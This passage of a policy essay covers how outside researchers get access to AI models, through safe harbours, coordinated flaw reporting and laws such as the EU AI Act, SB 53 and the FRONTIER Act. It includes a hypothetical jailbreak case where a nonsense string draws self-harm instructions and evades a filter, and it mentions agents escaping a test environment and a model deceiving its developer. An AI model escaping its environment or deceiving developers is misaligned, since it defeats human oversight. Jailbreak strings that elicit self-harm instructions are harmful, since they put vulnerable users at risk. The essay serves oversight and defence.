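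The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) called the research socially important and probably non-infringing, but advised against the exemption. The Office concluded that researchers were losing access because companies controlled the online services and enforced their terms of service, not because of section 1201, and it can't release anyone from a contract. The Librarian of Congress followed the advice.

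The reasoning still helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose allies in the Hacking Policy Council had asked for the clarification, lists three common techniques that the Office considered to be outside section 1201:

- using prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards;
- opening a new account after a ban;
- getting around limits on how fast a user can send queries.

A researcher threatened with a claim under section 1201 can now cite the Office's view, although a court might disagree. The other risks remain. Someone who opens a new account after a ban probably still breaches the terms of service, and the company might argue that the person no longer had authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Breaking encryption to study bias probably still violates section 1201.

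Petitions for the next round of exemptions closed in August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. Exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so anyone whose research falls outside the ten classes faces a long wait. The Office also intends to renew all but one of the existing exemptions.

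To succeed where the last petition failed, AI researchers should present a case in which a technical lock, rather than a contract, blocks their work. A good example would be an encrypted model stored on a phone. In 2024 the petition's supporters offered no evidence about AI built into devices.

### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne runs programmes through which companies invite outsiders to report flaws. In January 2026, it announced standard safe-harbour wording that covers AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Its older wording was written for ordinary software and did not suit AI research well. An analyst explained in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* that a flaw in an AI system may be an unintended bias or a way around a safety feature rather than a conventional bug.

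HackerOne's terms partly meet what Longpre and colleagues had asked for. HackerOne tells companies that they shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that they can't withdraw protection retroactively. If a company and a researcher disagree, they should look to established good practice, but no third party settles the dispute.

The framework has two large gaps. First, each company must opt in, and opting in doesn't widen the list of systems that people may test, so a company could display the safe harbour badge while leaving its main model off the list. Second, the framework protects researchers only from legal action by that company. The company doesn't promise to keep their accounts open, and if a shop adopts the safe harbour for a chatbot built on another company's model, the developer of that model isn't bound by it.

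### One flaw, several developers

A researcher who has safely found a flaw still has to decide whom to tell. The same flaw often affects models from several developers, but many researchers report it to only one of them or to nobody. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a shared system for reporting flaws that 34 authors proposed in 2025.

Suppose a researcher finds that adding a certain string of nonsense characters to a request gets a chatbot to give instructions for self-harm. The researcher sends 200 requests with the string and the same 200 without it. The chatbot complies with 46 of the requests that include the string and two of those that don't, so the string's success rate is 23%, give or take six percentage points.

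The researcher enters this in a standard flaw report, with the model's version, the times of the tests, the steps to reproduce the result, the policy that the output violates, and tags that help developers judge how urgent the flaw is. The report goes to a Disclosure Coordination Center, a body the group wants created. The centre finds that the string also works on models from two other developers. It alerts all three developers and a company that has built a counselling app on one of the models. They agree to keep the string confidential for 90 days, the usual period in software security.

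The first developer adds a filter that blocks the string, and the second retrains its model. The third has published its model's weights, so it can repair the next version but not the copies that people have already downloaded. The researcher then repeats the test on each repaired system with the original string and slightly altered ones. On the first developer's system, the original string now fails every time, but an altered one works in 31 of 200 requests, so the filter has not removed the flaw. The developer has to try again before the 90 days run out and the researcher publishes.

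Without the centre, the researcher might have told only the first developer, waited for it to add a filter, and then published an attack that still worked against the other two.

The group also wants developers to pay bounties for such findings. Many developers, including OpenAI, already pay researchers who find security flaws, but these programs often exclude harmful or biased output. Payment would help people who have no grant, though a developer that sets the prices also influences what people look for.

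A coordination centre couldn't force anyone to fix a flaw, and it would hold working attacks that criminals would like to steal. It would also struggle to find every affected product, because companies often don't disclose which model they use. Even so, the common format would help a standards committee compare flaws, which it can't do when researchers describe them in private emails to different companies.

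### Would bad actors pose as researchers?

Developers object that anyone they catch misusing a model could claim to be testing it. The problem is real, because someone who wants to make a poison and a researcher testing whether the model would help make one may type the same request. There are three main ways to deal with impostors.

| Reply | What happens to an impostor | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
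| Conduct rules | Anyone who hides a flaw, harms people or takes their data loses protection | The model may already have given the dangerous answer |
| Review after a suspension | The account stays closed unless a reviewer accepts the explanation | Honest researchers lose time while they wait |
| Approval in advance by a neutral body | A university or nonprofit turns the person away, or answers for the misuse | People without an institution may not get in |

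Rules about conduct are enough to limit a company's promise not to sue researchers. A court can examine what a person did, and someone who poisoned training data and never reported a flaw will find it hard to pass as a researcher. The company gives up very little by making the promise, because it can still sue anyone who breaks the rules.

Protecting accounts is riskier, because an impostor can do harm before anyone reviews the case. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register in advance, giving their institution, account, dates and the forbidden topics they will test. If the company's systems flag an account, staff look for a matching registration and may suspend the account as usual if there is none. If there is one, they check that the requests fit the plan and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. An independent reviewer hears any appeal, ideally within about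 30 days. If a company flags 10,000 accounts in a month and 40 are registered, its staff have only 40 plans to read.

Thirty days is a long time for the researcher, however, because Anthropic retires models on 60 days' notice. Approving researchers in advance avoids the interruption. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities and nonprofits give researchers access through the institutions' own keys, much as the University of Michigan served as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Under EU law, regulators also vet researchers who want data from large online platforms. But if developers choose the partner institutions, they can leave out their critics, and a scheme limited to universities might have excluded Southen.

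The sensible arrangement depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. In research on bias, copyright or bad medical advice, an impostor gains little, so registration and a quick appeal should be enough, and people without an institution should be able to register. In research on weapons or cyberattacks, a single answer could do serious damage, so it is reasonable to require advance approval, like the vetting developers already do for biology and security work. The objection justifies conditions on access to the most dangerous material, but not refusing to promise honest researchers that they won't be sued. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how safe harbours affect misuse.

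### Before starting

A researcher who plans to test a model without an invitation should take these steps first:

1. Check whether an open model can answer the question, since no company can suspend an account that the work doesn't need. Read the licence anyway. Llama 2's ended the user's rights if the model's outputs were used in intellectual property litigation.
2. Save dated copies of the company's terms of service, usage policy, disclosure policy and any safe harbour. Note which systems and flaws they cover, who judges good faith, and whether they protect accounts as well as ruling out lawsuits.
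3. Ask the company in writing about anything unclear, and don't treat silence as permission. Longpre and colleagues asked OpenAI about research exemptions and got no reply.
4. Write a plan with the purpose, methods, accounts, dates and forbidden topics, and lodge it with a university or another third party that can confirm the date. Register it with the company too if it offers a way to do so.
5. Have a lawyer read the plan, and find out whether the university or employer would pay for a legal defence.
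6. Rule out tests that could produce illegal images, expose other people's data or affect systems that belong to someone else. If private data appear unexpectedly, stop, report the flaw and delete the copies.
7. Decide who will receive the findings, how long they will have to make repairs, and how much harmful output the publication needs to show.
8. Keep the record of prompts and replies outside the account, so that a suspension doesn't destroy the evidence needed for an appeal.

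## Laws and agreements that require access

A safe harbour protects people who test a model from outside, but it doesn't oblige the developer to show them anything. Several laws and agreements do require developers to give access, mostly to regulators, government testers or approved evaluators. Only one, a European law on online platforms, gives academics a right of access they can claim themselves, and it doesn't cover AI models as such.

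| Who gets access | Instrument | Whom it binds | Largest penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| A state office, which receives reports only | California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
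| Government testers | US and UK testing agreements | Developers that agree to them | None | In use |
| Outside evaluators | EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | None of its own | In use |
| Licensed verifiers | FRONTIER Act | The largest US developers | $1 million per violation per day | A bill, introduced in July 2026 |
| An auditor hired by the company | White House Accord | Six companies | None | First deadline on 31 December |
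| Vetted researchers | EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | 6% of worldwide turnover | The Commission fined X in December 2025 |

### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can examine a model in stages:

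1. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission requests documents, giving its reasons and a deadline.
3. If the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A warning from its scientific panel can prompt such an investigation.
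4. For the evaluation, it can require access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code.
5. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

A developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access can face a fine even if its model turns out to be safe. For a company with a turnover of $5 billion, the maximum fine is $150 million.

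The Act's provision on access for evaluations mentions source code but not weights. Its phrase "technical means" probably covers weights, though a developer could dispute that. A larger gap is that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the Commission might have no power to require access to a similar model.

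The Commission must also protect trade secrets, and the Act doesn't require it to publish an evaluation. None had appeared by early December. The power will help officials decide what to do about a particular company, but a standards committee may learn little from it.

The Code of Practice gives outside evaluators two kinds of access to models that pose systemic risks. Before release, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the signatory looked for evaluators early and could not find any. A public call open for 20 business days counts as looking, so a signatory could offer poor terms, attract no applicants and claim the second exception.

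After releasing a model, signatories of the code must give an "adequate" number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to sue evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and not to train on the tests without permission. They can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days unless publishing them would make the risk materially worse. These terms are better than most of the contracts and safe harbours that developers have offered, but each company sets its own criteria for choosing applicants. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

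### Incident reports and audits in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to disclose safety information, but it doesn't give anyone the right to examine a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Smaller developers have lighter duties.

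All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition is narrow, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest, so outsiders can't yet see how often developers report incidents.

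A bill in Congress would use a wider definition. Six sponsors from both parties introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees, and it has not become law. The comparison below uses the definitions in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Event | Report under SB 53? | Report under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
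| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes |
| Agents escape a test environment and break into another company, and nobody is hurt | Only if they also deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably, as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define that term |
| A model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception | No | No |

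The second row describes the Hugging Face incident, the best-known case of agents escaping. A law passed so that officials would be warned about dangerous AI might not have required anyone to report it, which is a good argument for the wider definition.

The FRONTIER Act would also require much more access. Its duties depend on a developer's size, measured over three years:

- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI would need an independent audit every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. It could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.
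- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", or IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, with access to unredacted records at any time.

The public would see a redacted version of the audit. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge it. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day. A company that withheld records from its IVO for 30 days could owe $30 million.

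The company would still choose its own verifier, which gives an IVO a reason to be lenient. The bill partly counters this by requiring a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would license IVOs, to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This would reward strictness, but verifiers might also list every conceivable fault to protect themselves.

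The bill would stop states from imposing new requirements for auditing, verification and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. SB 53 is among the laws this provision targets, according to the summary. In California, a broader federal law that doesn't yet have rules, staff or licensed verifiers would replace a narrow law already in force.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies also promised to meet regularly and work out shared safety standards. Academics and standards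 bodies are not parties to the accord.

The accord creates no legal duty, and though it mentions possible future laws, it doesn't commit anyone to them. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates. Each company is to have an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract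 with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

The accord also doesn't say who may audit. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues that two developers could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from such rules, but under the accord as reported, a company could indeed hire the consultants who designed its controls to check them.

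### Government testers in Washington and London

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It focuses on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that such testing may be rigorous but isn't independent of the industry, since CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The testing also leaves out subjects such as privacy and the reliability of information.

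A June 2026 executive order called for a wider voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the administration declined to publish the framework, and that organisations on the left and the right asked for its release. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what a developer has to hand over, which exceptions apply or what happens if a model does badly.

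On 9 October the administration's task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A task force's announcement can't by itself make reporting a legal duty.

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on companies agreeing to give it access. The British minister for AI told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). A member of Parliament later asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had. The government replied that it doesn't give "a running commentary" on such tests (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*), so the public may never find out if a company refuses.

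Both institutes publish some results. In late 2024 they released joint reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering subjects such as biology and cyberattacks. The British institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, which helps others repeat its methods. In 2025 CAISI published a detailed comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It could download DeepSeek's weights, so it didn't need the company's permission to test or publish.

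The British arrangement broke down for several weeks in September 2026. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back until US officials had tested them, "Because they're American companies", as one official put it (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 12 October the administration had reversed the request. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of testing the latest models but cautious about how long the access would last (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

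In this case a foreign government interrupted the developer's cooperation, whereas evaluators usually worry that the developer itself will withdraw it. The institute had no legal right to insist that the cooperation continue. A British law requiring access might not have helped much, because a company facing contradictory demands from the British and US governments would probably have obeyed the US government.

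### Parliament's requests

Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, had already asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September what the Hugging Face incident meant for Britain's safety framework, what reporting rules applied, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

In November 2026 a UK parliamentary committee went further and asked for METR's unredacted report. Commons committees can formally call for witnesses and documents, but they have little power over a company or nonprofit in California, and the Commons hasn't fined anyone since 1666.

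A parliamentary committee has more power to obtain documents once someone brings them into Britain. In 2018 the Commons committee on digital matters wanted internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The head of an app company that was suing Facebook was visiting London with copies. Parliament sent an official to the executive's hotel and compelled the executive to hand them over, and the committee then published many of them. The committee obtained the documents only because of this chance visit, and a company can prevent a similar seizure by keeping its documents in its home country.

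Parliament could reasonably receive the redacted passages in confidence, because its members don't compete with Anthropic. But committees can publish what they obtain, as this one did in 2018, so the company would want firm assurances first. Without a secure way to handle such material, the committee would probably get a private briefing at best.

### A right for researchers: Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for a researcher's right of access. Suppose a university team wants to know how often a video platform recommends posts about self-harm to teenagers. Only the platform's internal records can answer that, and the team can seek them as follows:

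1. **Application.** The team applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, which is often Ireland. It can also apply through the regulator in its own country, which makes a first assessment.
2. **Vetting.** The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can protect the data. They must need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU or how well the platform deals with it, and they must promise to publish the results free of charge.
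3. **Decision.** The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.
4. **Objection.** The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide what the team needs, and the regulator decides within 15 days.
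5. **Delivery.** The platform sends the data or lets the team analyse them in a secure environment.

An application made on 1 March could take until late July to pass the fourth step, and delivery comes after that. This would be too slow for AI research, because Anthropic can retire a model on 60 days' notice. An AI version of the procedure would have to require the developer to keep the model available from the day of the application.

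Under this procedure, a regulator decides who qualifies and whether a claim of secrecy is justified, so the platform can't reserve access for researchers it likes. This is a major advantage over evaluators' contracts. Teams have been able to apply since the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

Article 40 also gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, a simpler right to data that anyone can already see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers request this data directly from the platform. Because no regulator handles the requests, platforms have found it easier to obstruct researchers. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. It found that X's terms prohibited researchers from collecting public data with their own software, and that its application process created unnecessary obstacles.

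In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches, and X appealed. The Commission had also made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over access to public data. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to enforce the right, but a team that wanted to study a 2024 election would have waited until long after the vote for that enforcement.

Social media platforms already store the posts and recommendations that researchers want, but many questions about an AI model require new experiments. If Article 40 were extended to AI, someone would therefore have to pay for the computing power and prevent misuse. The regulator could vet the team and approve its code, and the developer could then run that code on its own servers. At present Article 40 covers a chatbot only where it is part of a designated platform or search engine. Researchers can ask for the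 replies that Grok, xAI's chatbot, posts publicly on X, but not for access to Grok itself.

### Voluntary or compulsory?

The best argument for voluntary access is that it has let researchers see more than any law described here has so far. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and saw unreleased models, internal forecasts and measurements from training. The two sides can also change a voluntary agreement within days, while a law may take years to amend.

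Critics of mandates add that the methods are immature and that a law would make them hard to change. If a legislature had required in 2024 that every model reach a certain score on a fixed set of questions, the test would now be too easy for the best models, but companies would still have to run it. The danger is greater if the test contains mistakes. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of its FrontierMath problems, which would have been much harder if a statute had listed them.

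The FRONTIER Act contains a real example of the problem. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise this threshold but never lower it. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year. After two years, a model as capable as one at the threshold today would need only

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

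operations. A new company could train such a model without becoming a frontier developer under the Act.

Supporters of compulsory access reply that voluntary access fails when it is most needed, because a company with something to hide can decline, choose a narrow question or stop halfway. Anthropic stopped one review halfway when it cancelled METR's check on computing power. Under the White House Accord, companies can also pick the auditor. Evidence from voluntary access may therefore make the industry look safer than it is, because the companies that admit outsiders are likely to be those that expect a good report.

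The claim that methods are immature is a convincing objection to a law that prescribes a test or a pass mark, but a much weaker one to a law that requires a company to keep records, answer questions and give outsiders access. The AI Act leaves the choice of tests largely to the Commission and its experts. The FRONTIER Act would let each IVO propose its own methods, and would require officials to revoke its licence if those methods became obsolete.

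But the bill requires too much of its verifiers. Before licensing an IVO, officials would have to find that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed achieved "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. The bill defines this as mitigation that leaves a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. No evaluator can reliably measure those benefits or that risk, so officials would have to license organisations that cannot deliver what their plans promise, or license none. They would also have only 180 days to write the rules. A better first step would be to require IVOs to report what they saw, how they tested it and how uncertain they are.

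Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that goes further, requiring the most powerful developers to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release. This would prevent developers from avoiding scrutiny, but it would also make the whole country depend on one official set of tests.

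Another drawback of requiring access by law is that a company may give only what the law demands, with lawyers present throughout. Even with a court's backing, the publishers suing OpenAI spent months on searches that OpenAI's engineers could probably have explained in an afternoon. A good law would therefore set minimum rules for who may apply, who decides, how soon the company must answer, which records it must keep, and what the evaluator may publish. Companies and evaluators could still agree on more.

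### Who has no right of access

Most of the people who could use access still have no right to it:

- **Academics who study AI models.** No instrument above lets them demand a model, its training data or its usage logs. The Code of Practice comes closest, but a company decides whether an applicant qualifies.
- **Particular evaluators.** The accord and the FRONTIER Act require a company to hire somebody. Neither gives METR, or a critic that the company dislikes, a right to be chosen.
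- **People who study everyday harms.** The American bills and agreements concentrate on catastrophe and security. An economist studying jobs or a doctor studying medical advice has to rely on public models and the developer's goodwill.
- **People without an institution.** The artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, would not qualify as a vetted researcher even if Article 40 covered image generators.
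- **Standards committees.** They receive whatever regulators and evaluators are free to publish.
- **Most governments.** A country without a leading developer or a market as large as the EU's has little to bargain with, and even Britain lost access for a time.

A legal right to access would not be enough for many of these people. Hatheway writes that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry. A university team that won access to a leading model might still lack the machines to run its experiments and the specialists to interpret the results. Hatheway proposes independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing resources and money from governments and donors. Such institutes would be the most likely to make good use of an AI version of Article 40.
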